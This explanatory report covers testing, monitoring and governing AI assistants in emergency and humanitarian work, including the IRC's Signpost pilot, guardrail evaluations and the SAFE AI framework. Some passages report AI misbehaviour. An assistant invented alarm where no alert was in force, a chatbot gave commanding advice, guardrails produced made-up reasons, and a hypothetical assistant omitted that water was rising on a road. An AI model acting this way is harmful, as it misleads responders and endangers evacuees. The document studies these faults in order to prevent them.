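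The effect of review on workload is unclear. The results table shows lower workload with review, but the paper's text reverses the two scores. The comparison with handwritten code also makes the system look better than it should, since few rescue teams would write a program in the middle of a search. Ji and colleagues claim that the confirmation step completely removes the risk of the model's errors during execution. This claim is too strong, because a person can confirm a faulty plan, and six in 100 reviewed missions still failed.

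An emergency operations centre could copy two features without drones. Staff should approve the exact message that will go to the driver, because a summary may leave out the road or the departure time. The reason for rejecting a draft should also carry over to the next one, so that the assistant doesn't propose the same flooded road again. Each reason needs an expiry time, or it will become outdated.

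The screen also has to show what the system is unsure of. In *Learning-enabled collaborative intelligence in search and rescue robotics*, Shuvo, Fime and colleagues (2026) point out that operators can properly supervise robots only if the robots communicate well. In their review, they found no rescue system that carried uncertainty all the way from the robots' learning to the operator.

### Warnings to the public

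Public warnings need particular care because the agency can't recall them once they reach people's phones. After Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that the manager had made it with a chatbot to get people to focus on the local risk, and that it was inaccurate. The manager knew the audience but needed a meteorologist to check the forecast before publication.

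Bittle writes that most emergency management agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but that experts believe its use is already widespread in state and local offices. Chatbots are attractive because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs, and a chatbot can help with both.

Some parts of a warning are easy to check. Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings* lists what a message should contain: the sender, the hazard, the place and people at risk, the time and what to do. American phone alerts come in 90- and 360-character versions, and software can check the length and flag a message that contains no time. *CrisiText* (Gonella, 2025) paired warnings that follow experts' written guidelines with three kinds of weaker ones, and tested an automatic editor for such messages. An editor of this kind may improve the wording,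 but it can't verify conditions on the ground, such as whether floodwater has reached a particular street.

The reviewer should also ask whether a warning is needed. In Fadurudeen's test, an assistant with a neutral prompt and a working alert feed raised some level of alarm in 28 of 32 cases where no alert was in force. With the developer's usual prompt, which told it not to invent urgency, it raised none.

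An agency can't count on recipients to notice a mistake in a message. Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, describes research in which people often found AI-generated emergency messages more credible than human-written ones. The forecaster and a second reader therefore have to find any errors before the message goes out.

### A shelter and a six-hour-old road report

At 4 pm on the third day of a hypothetical flood, an assistant recommends sending the 120 registered evacuees in Eastfield to the high school shelter via River Road. It says the road is open and the shelter has 200 free places. The road report dates from 10 am.

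1. **Automatic check, 4.01 pm.** The agency doesn't allow anyone to move people on the basis of a road report more than two hours old. The software marks the road as unconfirmed, holds the plan and notes that it needs the commander's approval. The shelter figure passes, because someone uploaded it at 3.30 pm.

2. **Sources and dates, 4.04 pm.** The planning officer opens the road report and reads "open, water rising at the underpass". The assistant had left out the second half. The officer also sees that a volunteer counted the free places at 1 pm, well before the upload. Neither fact is necessarily wrong, but both need a fresh answer. Meanwhile, the commander lets the buses drive to Eastfield by Hill Road, where a crew is already working, and wait there.

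3. **Missing places and groups, 4.08 pm.** A liaison officer compares the evacuee list with the county's register of care homes. One home in Eastfield has 18 residents and four staff on duty. None of them has registered, and the home's phone line is dead.

4. **Field check, 4.10 to 4.22 pm.** A dispatcher asks a fire crew what they can see at the underpass, and they report water too deep for a bus. The crew on Hill Road drives its full length and finds it clear. On the way they stop at the care home, where all 22 people are still inside and six use wheelchairs. By phone, the high school's manager reports 90 free places. A college, also on Hill Road, has 60 and a step-free entrance.

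5. **Decision, 4.25 pm.** The planning officer rejects the first plan and enters the reasons as constraints: no River Road, 142 people and no more than 90 at the high school. The assistant drafts a new order. The deputy commander, who has not seen the first plan, compares the draft with the crews' notes and calls both shelters to hold the places. The commander adds a fallback in case Hill Road floods, then approves the order.

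6. **Record, 4.27 pm.** A clerk saves both versions with the names, times and reasons. If the same problem turns up again in next week's log, the agency will know that its software is treating upload times as observation times.

The corrected instruction reads:

> Take 90 registered Eastfield residents to the high school and 30 to the college. Send two wheelchair-accessible minibuses to the care home and take its 18 residents and four staff to the college. Use only Hill Road, which a crew found clear at 4.20 pm. River Road is flooded at the underpass. Radio the Hill Road crew before each departure. If water reaches Hill Road, hold everyone at Eastfield church hall. The incident commander approved this plan at 4.25 pm. Review it at 5 pm.

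The checks took 25 minutes, but the evacuees lost less time than that because the buses were driving to Eastfield for part of it. The order still leaves out anyone on neither list, such as a family sleeping in a car. Before the last bus leaves, its crew should ask the passengers who else is still in Eastfield.

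## How can an assistant be tested before deployment and monitored afterwards?

An agency can test an assistant in stages, starting where mistakes do no harm. It can first try the assistant on past emergencies and in exercises, then run it alongside normal work without acting on its output, and finally check samples of its output in real use. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, likewise recommends testing at every phase from planning to monitoring. Academic benchmarks cannot replace these tests.

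Signpost AI is the most detailed public example of testing and monitoring an assistant in humanitarian work. It belongs to the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation whose Signpost service gives displaced people information about shelter, health care and legal rights. Staff called moderators, many of them displaced themselves, answer questions one to one through messaging apps.

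### Define the permitted use

An agency needs to specify what an assistant may be used for, because "suitable for emergencies" is too broad to test. It might write, "Planning officers may use the assistant to find and summarise reports from the past 48 hours, in English or Bengali. They may not use it to rank districts or choose routes." Testers can then write cases for each part of the statement, and a manager can tell when someone has gone beyond it.

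In its early guidance for staff, Signpost ruled out letting a generative chatbot answer clients directly until it had adequately tested one. It started by exploring whether a chatbot could work in a narrower role, as a copilot that suggests replies to moderators.

According to Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer*, the early chatbot searched almost 30,000 of the service's own articles and had 166 written rules, including one to admit when the articles held no answer. A further step checked each draft against 58 rules and rewrote it if it broke one. The chatbot still gave wrong answers, and it could become "overly empathetic". Only testing can establish how often a chatbot behaves as its developers intended.

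### Decide what counts as a good answer

Signpost drew its quality criteria mainly from the principles that its human moderators already followed. It started with three:

- **Trauma-informed:** the answer matches the client's tone and offers suitable emotional support.
- **Client-centred:** the answer is clear, addresses the client's most pressing concern and does more than copy a standard text.
- **Safe:** the answer protects confidentiality, avoids stereotypes and political statements, and refers the client to an expert when necessary.

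The fourth, managing expectations, came from protection officers, the staff who look after people at risk of violence or exploitation. They noticed that the chatbot was giving people orders, and wanted it to write that contacting an organisation "would be a good first step" instead. A displaced person may know of a danger that the chatbot has no information about. For example, "Go to the police" could be harmful advice for someone without papers.

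The same objection applies to a tool for responders. "Send a truck to the east bank" encourages the officer to obey, whereas "Sixty families need water; nobody has confirmed the road since Monday" leaves the officer to decide what to do. But an approved evacuation message should be direct, so the criterion has to depend on how the message will be used.

Signpost considered making accuracy a separate criterion but decided that its four criteria already covered some of the same ground. This is a weakness, at least for an emergency team, because an answer can be kind, clear and modest while giving the address of a shelter that closed last week. A response team should score accuracy and omissions separately, so that a high score for tone can't offset a wrong address.

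### Build cases from past emergencies

Testers can replay a past emergency by giving the assistant reports in the order the team received them. For example, they can load only the reports that had arrived by 9 am on the second day and ask the questions officers asked that morning, then add the reports from the next six hours and ask again. The assistant fails if it still recommends a bridge that a 2 pm report describes as broken, even if the same answer was correct at 9 am.

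Each test case needs two answer keys, one with what a careful officer could have concluded at the time and one with what turned out to be true. Suppose nobody had reported from a district by nine, and a later survey found 15,000 people in need there. The right answer at nine is that no reports have come in. An assistant that answers "15,000" has either guessed or learned about the disaster from its training text. Changing the names and numbers makes it harder for the assistant to rely on that text, and using small emergencies from the agency's own files probably makes it harder still.

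Test questions should come from message logs, with the spelling mistakes left in. Developers tend to write questions that suit their tool, as Cal Fire's testers apparently did when they overlooked the phrase "go bag". Signpost originally specified 100 questions with 100 answers for each country. That is enough to expose common faults, but it could miss rare ones.

### Remove and corrupt some of the data

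The next step is to damage the test data on purpose and see whether the assistant notices. The table gives some examples.

| Change to the data | A good answer | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every report from one district | Names the district and states that it has no reports | Leaves the district out |
| Upload Monday's road report again on Thursday | Gives Monday as the date of the observation | Presents the road as open today |
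| Add a second, conflicting shelter count | Gives both counts with their times | Picks one |
| Disconnect the weather alerts | States that the alerts are unavailable | Describes calm weather |
| Swap the names of two similar villages in one report | Points out the mismatch with other reports | Sends aid to the wrong village |

Testers should ask each question twice, once with the intact data and once with damaged data. If the assistant gives the same number of people in need after testers delete every report about them, the number didn't come from the reports. This comparison can reveal guessing even when the guess is right.

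The last row is the hardest because there may be no other report that mentions either village. If there isn't one, the assistant can't reasonably be expected to detect the swap, and the agency has learned that it needs a field check for that kind of information.

### Test every working language

A tool can pass all these tests in English and still fail in the language a volunteer uses. Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) is a public data set for measuring such gaps. It has 655 annotated items and 120 prompts, which experts wrote based on what migrants and asylum seekers need to know. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered in English and in Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish or Pashto. Native speakers from Respond Crisis Translation scored the answers for practicality, accuracy, tone, fairness, safety and willingness to provide information.

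The accuracy scores should be treated with some caution because the evaluators could search the web for the laws and organisations in an answer but did not always verify them fully. The data set also includes scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no search tool, so it could judge only whether a fact seemed plausible. It also scored some of its own answers.

If the 655 items were spread evenly, each model would have about 55 in each language pair. A sample that size could reveal a large difference in quality but could easily miss a dangerous answer that appears once in 100 questions.

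Agencies would like software to do this scoring. A guardrail is a program, often a language model, that checks another model's answers against a written policy. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani combined her humanitarian scenarios with his guardrail software. They put 30 questions, each in English and Farsi, to the same three models. Three guardrails then scored each answer twice, once against an English policy and once against a Farsi version with the same meaning. Ideally, the policy's language would not affect the score.

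The table gives the number of answers, out of 60, for which it made a substantial difference. For FlowJudge and Glider, this means the score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. GPT-5-nano gave only a pass or fail, so its figures count reversed verdicts, averaged over three runs.

| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers | GPT-4o's answers | Mistral Small's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
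| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Glider | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6 | 8 | 13 |

FlowJudge was mainly lenient, though it looks the most reliable here. A Farsi-speaking researcher gave Mistral Small's English answers an average of 4.10 out of 5 and its Farsi answers 3.55. FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave them 4.20 and 4.65. It also reversed the researcher's ranking of GPT-4o's English and Farsi answers. An agency that trusted FlowJudge would have concluded that both models worked better in Farsi, although the researcher, the only human judge, found the opposite.

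The guardrails also produced made-up reasons for their judgments. Glider marked one answer down for misusing names that did not appear in it. FlowJudge approved an answer about the deadline for an asylum appeal in Italy as factual, although it could not look up the law and the models disagreed about the number of days.

Checking an assistant's answers takes knowledge of the local situation as much as of the language. Pakzad and Nissani point out that seemingly harmless advice, such as to contact one's embassy, could expose a political refugee to arrest or deportation. An agency should therefore have someone who knows both the language and the situation score a sample of answers, and should rely on a guardrail only where its scores agree with that person's. One person's scores are weak evidence for judging a guardrail, though, and adding a second scorer would give the agency some idea of how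 much people disagree.

### Work out how many tests are enough

A serious error is one that could injure someone or deprive them of aid before anyone corrects it. If the assistant makes no such errors in 300 tests, that is encouraging, but its true rate of serious errors could still be above zero.

If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through *n* tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

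(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.0%

When the tests find no errors, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same upper bound. If only 30 of the 300 tests were in Hausa, the bound for Hausa is 9.5%. If field staff ask 50 questions a week in Hausa, the tests can't rule out four or five serious errors a week. The assistant may be much better than that, but the agency has no evidence that it is.

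Testing an assistant in every language takes a lot of staff time. ABC News reported in 2024 that Signpost's chatbots operated in four countries and responded in 11 languages. Running 300 tests in each language would produce 3,300 answers. At five minutes per answer, scoring them would take 275 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work for one person. An agency without that time could release the tool in two languages and, in the others, require a speaker of the language to approve every answer.

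One serious error in 300 tests raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. If developers fix that error and run the same 300 cases again, a perfect score is weak evidence because they have adjusted the tool to those cases, so they need to test it on new ones.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred questions about one flood, or 30 wordings of each of ten questions, provide much less information than 300 different situations.

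A well-staffed organisation can run larger tests. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand for a web trial of GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant for questions about public services. Finding no errors in that many independent pairs would put the upper bound on the error rate near 0.3%. The team later gave 641 people access through an app, and they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. This limited release let the team see real questions while exposing few people to mistakes.

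### Run exercises with the whole team

An exercise tests the assistant and its reviewers together. The organisers can release reports over several hours, some of them wrong, and have a colleague who knows the true condition of a road share it only with those who phone. If the assistant recommends the road and nobody phones to check, the team has failed the test, even if the assistant summarised its sources well.

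After an exercise in which a team uses the assistant, the organisers count the wrong orders the team sent out, the needs nobody addressed and the time taken. Similar teams should do the same exercise without the assistant for comparison.

Deciding which orders were wrong can be difficult, and a comparison with hurricane forecasting shows why. If an AI model predicts where a hurricane's centre will be in three days, forecasters can later measure how far the centre was from the predicted position. They can repeat this for every forecast in a season and score rival models on the same storms, because people's belief in a forecast doesn't change a storm's path.

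Coordination advice is hard to judge by its results because following it changes what happens. Suppose an assistant recommends moving the only large pump to a hospital, and the hospital stays dry while a nearby school floods. The pump may have saved the hospital, or the hospital might have stayed dry without it, in which case the pump should have gone to the school. Nobody can see what would have happened under the other plan. A good decision can also end badly, so scoring plans by their results alone would reward luck. An agency may order only a few evacuations in ten years, too few for the luck to average out.

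An agency can still check the factual parts of the advice, such as whether the road was open and how many beds were free, much as it can check the position of a storm. Experts can judge the rest of the plan using only the information available at the time, without knowing the outcome or whether a person or an AI wrote it. For frequent, low-risk work, the agency could randomly choose which shifts use the assistant, then compare errors and waiting times. In exercises, organisers can test two plans against the same flood, though the results depend on their assumptions about how the water and the people would behave.

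### Run the tool beside normal work

In a shadow run, the assistant produces guidance from live data, but the officers making decisions can't see it. After the shift, an evaluator compares the guidance with what the officers decided. The officers may have been wrong, so where the two disagree, someone who doesn't know which answer came from the assistant should check both against the original messages.

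A shadow run can reveal problems that a clean test set misses, such as a feed that arrives an hour late or a partner who sends photographs of handwritten lists. It can't show whether officers would have followed bad advice, because they never saw the assistant's output. A month without a disaster also provides little evidence about how the assistant would perform in a flood, so agencies in regions with few disasters will have to rely more on exercises.

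### What Signpost's pilot measured

Signpost then showed drafts to staff during real work. In October 2026, the research chief of the International Rescue Committee (IRC) wrote in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* (Annan, 2026) that moderators and protection officers had scored answers for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77% over that time, consistent with the roughly 75% in the IRC's own account.

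Annan names only the three original standards, so the 77% may not count commanding language as a fault. She also doesn't report how many answers staff scored or the results for each language. If staff had scored 100 answers at the end, a result of 77% would be compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 85%. A 25-point rise is large enough that the improvement is probably real, but some of it could come from easier questions or more generous scoring.

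The productivity figure is less certain. The IRC reports an increase of nearly 70%, but Annan explains that staff reported working about 70% faster, and people can misjudge their own speed. If the figure is accurate, a moderator who used to handle ten messages an hour could now handle 17, with roughly three and a half minutes for each. About four of the 17 drafts would fail the quality standards.

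The IRC had a person review every response from the tool before it was sent, and kept the most sensitive questions from the model altogether. This was sensible, though human review would not have removed every fault. If moderators caught 80% of the failures, nearly five drafts in 100 would still have reached clients with something wrong, perhaps only in tone.

Later figures are less useful for judging quality. The funder data.org lists six pilot countries, 9,202 people served, eight added languages and 99% uptime in *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*. Uptime measures only whether the software is running, so a chatbot with perfect uptime can still give out an outdated clinic address.

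Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) describes SignpostChat, which the IRC began piloting in Mexico in July 2026. The IRC first tested it in simulations, using AI-assisted evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The team then tested how it sorts messages by risk until it behaved reliably in those trials. The agent now answers some people directly and flags some of those conversations for later review, but it passes the most sensitive cases to a caseworker immediately.

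Most people in the Mexico pilot receive a first reply in under ten seconds, whereas the team sometimes took days. One family found a shelter the same day. Cisco helps fund the work, and these early results concern speed and individual stories. Judging the move from approving every answer to checking some of them requires knowing how often the agent answers a message it should have passed to a person, because a fast reply to someone in danger may delay the call they need.

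### Results that should stop a deployment

An agency should write down its stopping rules before testing, because a team that has spent a year on a tool will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The rules below are one reasonable set.

| Result | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| One serious error within the permitted use | Stop, find the cause and test again with new cases |
| The assistant treats a district without reports as a district without needs | Bar it from summarising or ranking needs |
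| Too few tests in one language to meet the agency's error limit | Leave that language out, or have a speaker approve every answer |
| Teams make worse decisions with the assistant in exercises | Stop, even if its own answers score well |
| Nobody has time to monitor the tool | Don't launch it |

A serious error should stop the deployment regardless of the average score. Otherwise, 99 harmless answers could outweigh one that sends a family through deep water. But whether a tool passes also depends on how it will be used. Signpost's 77% was too low for unsupervised answers, yet good enough for drafts that a trained moderator would read. Signpost's 2025 plans included a formal go/no-go test for direct answers, based on a list of possible harms and patterns in the pilot's failures. That strand of work was about a third complete at the time of publication.

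Some pilots stop before they produce a clear result. ReliefWeb, a UN information service that publishes more than 50,000 humanitarian reports a year, worked with the technology company Dataminr on two tools. One translated reports from Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian into English, and the other extracted figures such as the number of people affected. ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information* reports that both tools reached proof of concept but neither went into production. Staffing changes and a wider reorganisation ended the work before the team had finished testing.

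The team could not settle difficult questions about the consistency and validation of the figures. For example, one report may count everyone in a flooded district as affected, while another counts only those who lost their homes. Software can copy both numbers correctly and still produce a misleading total. ReliefWeb published its code and guidance, and rightly did not treat a working demonstration as a validated tool.

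### Keep checking after launch

An assistant can become less accurate without any change to its software, because shelters close, phone numbers change and the person who updated the documents moves to another job. *Test, launch and maintain*, chatbot guidance from the University of Notre Dame in the United States, warns that a neglected chatbot "keeps answering, just increasingly wrongly". It advises reading the conversation logs weekly for the first month and monthly after that. During a disaster, when a shelter list can go out of date in an hour, a team should read some of the logs every day.

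A random sample is essential, because complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose the assistant gives 200 answers a week and a colleague checks 20 of them. If 5% of answers are wrong, the colleague has a 64% chance of finding at least one error that week and 98% over four weeks. If only 1% are wrong, the weekly chance is 18%. The agency should therefore take extra samples from high-risk topics and less common languages, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

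Other signals are easier to collect. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a tool that summarises conversations for crisis helplines. Its developers tracked accuracy ratings, supervisors' comments and counsellors' edits to the summaries. A sudden rise in edits suggests that something has broken, but a fall may mean either that the summaries have improved or that tired staff have stopped correcting them.

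Signpost also planned to measure how often searches of its articles found nothing, to help identify gaps in its information. An operations centre could track this for each place. If officers keep asking about a village and their searches find nothing, someone should try to contact the village.

Signpost hoped that having software score some inquiries would cut the time people spent on evaluation by 80%. The guardrail results suggest that people should still score a sample in every language to check the software's scores. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes combining automated tests against known answers with expert review of the conversation logs.

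The agency should also rerun its full test set whenever the supplier changes the model or staff change the instructions or the document store. It should add every serious error from live use to the set, along with some new cases. If the assistant makes a serious error, the duty officer needs the authority to switch it off for that task immediately, and staff need to know how to do the task without it.

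Testing and monitoring require staff whose jobs continue after the pilot. Andre Heller, who led Signpost, says that cuts to American and European aid in 2025 put the project under pressure and that the IRC merged its technology team with another. The IRC continued the work, but a smaller agency might keep the chatbot and lose the only person who reads its logs. The launch budget should therefore include the monitoring post. If the post falls vacant, the agency should return to approving every answer or switch the assistant off.

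## What do humanitarian AI governance frameworks require?

A governance framework for humanitarian AI sets out who may approve a tool, what the agency must check first, and what people affected by the tool can find out and challenge. The 2026 SAFE AI framework covers all of this in detail. It is voluntary, so it binds an agency only if the agency writes it into its own policy or a donor makes it a condition of funding.

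SAFE AI stands for Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, with British government funding. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) set out version 1.1 in May. According to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, version 1.2 replaced it in August and kept the same four stages, three risk tiers and central record. The detailed rules and figures below come from version 1.1, so an agency that adopts the framework should check them against the newer text.

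### Four stages, each with a chance to stop

An agency works through four stages, and each ends in a formal decision about whether to continue.

1. **Problem definition.** Staff describe the problem in plain language without mentioning AI, and confirm that it appears in their existing needs assessments. "We need a ranking tool" fails this test. "We hear about needs in the northern districts four days late" passes, and the answer may turn out to be a radio. Staff also check that they have the data, money and skills.

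2. **Design.** The team works out who would suffer if the tool made a mistake, involves affected people, and chooses the type of model and where it will run.

3. **Development.** The agency buys or builds the tool, tests it and compares the supplier's claims with its own results.

4. **Deployment and monitoring.** The agency publishes a record of the tool, tells affected communities about it and watches how it performs. Each review leads to one of five outcomes: continue, change how staff use the tool, send the problem to the supplier, pause, or retire the tool.

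McElhinney and colleagues list six conditions under which an agency should pause, redesign or stop if it can't fix the problem:

- Affected people have no real way to seek a correction.
- Nobody is clearly accountable.
- The tool reuses data in ways people would not expect.
- It weighs heavily on people who cannot opt out.
- It replaces essential human judgement.
- The main reason for using it is urgency, cost or pressure from donors.

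Urgency applies to almost every tool in a disaster, so the important part of the last condition is whether the agency also has evidence that the tool helps.

A documented decision not to use AI counts as a successful result. This rule is useful because a team that has spent months on a project may otherwise treat stopping as failure.

### The owner and the records

Each tool needs a senior responsible owner, a named person with the authority to pause, change or retire it. The team that builds the tool should not also approve its launch. An existing risk committee can give approval, so the agency does not need to create a new one. In an office of six people, this separation may be hard to achieve, and a colleague from another agency might have to review the tool.

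The impact assessment is a workshop in which technical, programme and data protection staff answer a set list of questions. Every use needs a first round before the agency commits to AI, and riskier uses need a second, longer round before anyone builds or launches the tool. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) includes four red lines in the first round. The agency must stop if it cannot prevent the tool from creating serious protection risks, spreading dangerous misinformation at scale, excluding groups in ways nobody can detect, or making the agency unacceptably dependent on a supplier.

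The agency records its answers and decisions on a Transparency Card. The short version, for low-risk internal tools, should take less than an hour to complete. The full version adds detailed evidence on risks, data, testing and community involvement. Before launch, the agency publishes a summary that includes the tool's purpose, its known limits and who is accountable. A good Card is one that a frontline worker could share with someone during an ordinary conversation.

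Technical assurance means gathering evidence that the tool works where people will use it. It covers seven qualities from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency: reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, explainability and accountability. Before launch, the humanitarian agency records what performance it considers acceptable so that it can later tell whether the tool has gotten worse.

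However, version 1.1 does not set a minimum group of tests or any pass marks. One agency might accept a wrong road report in one of every 20 answers and another in only one of every 500, and both could complete the process. This makes it harder for outsiders to compare tools across agencies, which is one of the framework's main aims. The tests with missing and outdated reports described earlier would be a reasonable starting point for a shared minimum.

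### What the supplier has to agree to

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. McElhinney and colleagues advise it to secure the right to audit the tool throughout the contract and for a set period afterwards. For a low-risk tool, a short clause may be enough. For riskier tools, the contract should allow third-party audits, state how often they happen, and let the agency share the findings.

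The contract should also cover liability for harm, ownership of data, and how the agency can leave with its data in a usable form. The supplier must give notice of important changes to the model, and for high-risk tools the agency should be able to delay an update until it has checked the effects. For example, if a supplier updates a model without notice on the second night of a flood, and the assistant stops labelling districts that have sent no reports, the planning officer may take the missing labels as a sign that those districts are fine.

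If a supplier refuses the minimum terms, the agency should not use its product. This could rule out many commercial products for a small charity, which is unlikely to get a large technology company to change its contract. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that agencies jointly press such suppliers. An openly available model avoids the negotiation, but the agency then has to record the version, monitor it and decide when to withdraw it without a supplier's help.

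### When something goes wrong

The agency needs an incident plan before it launches any medium- or high-risk tool. Incidents include an output that may have harmed someone, a wrong output that staff acted on, with real consequences, a data breach, or an action that an AI agent had no permission to take.

Whoever notices a problem logs it at once, even if they only suspect it. They or their manager then tell the responsible owner, within 24 hours for medium- and high-risk tools and within 48 hours for low-risk ones. The owner first protects anyone still in danger, which may mean switching the tool off or reversing a decision. Staff then investigate, inform the people affected, update the Card and decide whether the tool can still be used. If a medium- or high-risk tool causes an incident of at least medium severity, an independent reviewer joins the investigation.

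A 24-hour limit suits an error in a monthly food list but is far too long for a wrong evacuation route, so an emergency operations centre should set its own limit in minutes.

McElhinney and colleagues also warn that a long period without incidents does not prove safety, and they advise the agency to check whether its reporting system works. This is sound advice because an error in an internal summary can easily go unnoticed.

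### The three risk tiers

The amount of work depends on the risk of the use, whatever the size of the agency.

| Tier | Criteria | Expected time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Baseline | Mainly internal; staff can easily reverse the result; no direct influence on decisions about people | 1–2 days | First impact assessment and short Card |
| 2: Enhanced | Shapes priorities, targeting or operations, with human oversight; may use community data | 1–2 weeks | Both impact assessments, full Card, technical assurance and targeted community involvement |
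| 3: High risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information; faces the public or runs automatically at scale; errors are costly | Varies, and continues during use | As for Tier 2, plus full community co-design, continuous monitoring and probably outside specialists |

The same software can belong in different tiers depending on its use. Translating a report for a colleague is usually low risk, but an error in translating a patient's words during medical triage could be fatal. If staff are unsure which tier applies, they choose the higher one.

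The estimate for Tier 2 looks optimistic. The second impact assessment requires evidence that affected people have meaningfully shaped the design, and the guidance recommends several workshops over time. An agency might manage this in two weeks if it already has close ties with the community and a well-tested tool, but probably not if it is starting from nothing.

After launch, heavily used or public-facing tools in Tiers 2 and 3 need a formal review at least every three months, and less-used Tier 1 tools need one at least every six. Someone should also read a sample of outputs each month from any tool that generates text.

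### Classifying three uses

| Use | Tier | Reason | What would change the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal notes | 1 | Colleagues can check the summary and correct it | Adding data about affected people, or using the summary to plan operations |
| Ranking districts for aid | 2 | The ranking influences who gets help first, but a coordinator decides | Sending aid automatically in ranked order, or a coordinator who merely approves the list |
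| Answering affected people directly | 3 | A wrong answer can cut someone off from help or put them in danger | Already in the highest tier; new topics or languages call for a fresh assessment |

The first use is simple as long as the notes concern something like a staff meeting. The tools include an example in which someone shares an AI summary of a situation report to help plan staff movements. The summary leaves out an important development, and a colleague notices the omission only by checking the original. The example is listed under Tier 1, but a summary that regularly shapes movement plans meets the criteria for Tier 2. McElhinney and colleagues caution that internal use alone does not guarantee the lowest tier.

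Ranking districts is the hardest of the three to classify. It belongs in Tier 2 only if the coordinator has the time, information and authority to change the order. If a coordinator has approved 50 rankings in a row without a change, the agency should find out why. The rankings may be good, or the software may in effect be making the decision, in which case Tier 3 is safer.

A ranking tool can also cross a red line. If it ranks districts by the number of reports received, it may put a district with no phone signal at the bottom. An agency that cannot detect this would be excluding people without knowing it, and should not use the tool for ranking. A separate list of every district, marking those that have sent no reports, might be enough to make the problem visible.

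A tool can move into a higher tier as staff use it in new ways, without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose an office approves an assistant in January for meeting notes. During a flood in March, an officer pastes in field reports that contain names and locations. A week later, a coordinator asks the assistant which three districts need help most. The office is now using the same software as a Tier 2 tool, with only a Tier 1 assessment.

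Agencies should reassess a tool when its use expands, its model or data changes, the setting becomes more sensitive, or people complain. Staff ignoring the tool's outputs or finding ways around it is also a warning sign. Supervisors who talk to these staff may learn about problems long before they appear in a performance report.

### How much human review?

Under SAFE AI's general rule, staff should treat AI output as a recommendation for a human expert to evaluate, unless a mistake would have only minor consequences. For low-stakes internal uses, checking a sample may be enough.

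The detailed guidance is less consistent. In the Tier 1 table, one entry makes human oversight optional and lets the AI act alone, while another requires a person to review every output before anyone acts on it. For Tier 2, an entry on unreliable information lets a system act while a person supervises and can intervene. An agency ranking districts should instead follow the general rule and have a coordinator approve each ranking, because a supervisor may not notice that a district is missing until the trucks have left.

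Tier 3 calls for strict human approval and limits the AI to recommendations, which is hard to combine with a chatbot that replies in seconds. Separate guidance on chatbots allows generated answers on low-risk topics such as office hours, recommends fixed text from experts for sensitive topics, and advises against generating any mental health advice. The International Rescue Committee's Mexico pilot, which answers some people directly, is closer to this guidance than to a rule that a person must approve every answer.

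For Tier 3, the tools also suggest ways to make reviewers more careful, such as adding a manual step so that nobody can accept an output without looking at it, or having staff write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting it. Both make accepting an output take more effort, which seems sensible given the earlier evidence that people correct fewer errors when correction is extra work.

Two other suggestions, displaying the model's confidence and training staff on automation bias, have weaker support. Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the disaster-image tests, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors despite having taken a course on AI. Training may help, but an agency shouldn't rely on it in place of a field check.

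### What affected people can know and challenge

Under SAFE AI, people should be able to know when automation influences a decision about them, understand how, and contest the result. McElhinney and colleagues call these rights, but the framework creates no binding obligations, so in practice they are promises an agency makes when it adopts the framework.

The promises extend to people who never use the tool. *SAFE AI Framework*, an online summary by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, gives the example of a refugee whose data passes through several agencies. Every system that processes the data can affect her, although she may never see any of them. A family in a district that a ranking tool overlooks is in a similar position.

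The agency should notify people before launch, in their own language and through channels they already use. For a ranking tool, the notice might read:

> We use software to help decide which districts to visit first. It counts reports from phones and clinics, so it can miss places with no signal. If we have missed your area, you can tell a volunteer at the church hall. A staff member will check and can change the order.

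This notice tells people what the software does, where it may fail and who can correct it. It could also prompt people to send reports that the agency lacked. But a text message would not reach the district with the broken phone mast, so someone has to deliver the notice there by radio or in person.

To let people contest a decision, an agency needs a complaints address, logs that show how the AI tool influenced the decision, and a person who can change it in time. According to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Ethical AI use and decision making in humanitarian work* (2026), affected people often have no way to challenge or correct AI outputs about them.

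Communities also take part in the design. For Tier 1, staff mainly need to consider whether the tool could affect people indirectly. Tier 2 requires targeted involvement, and Tier 3 requires full co-design, in which affected people share in the decisions from the start, including the final choice, rather than only giving opinions. The agency should pay participants for their time and explain clearly how the tool can fail. Participants can help decide what the tool must never do, test it in their own languages, and require the agency to pause or stop it at a formal review. An agency that can't offer this influence over a Tier 3 tool should not launch it.

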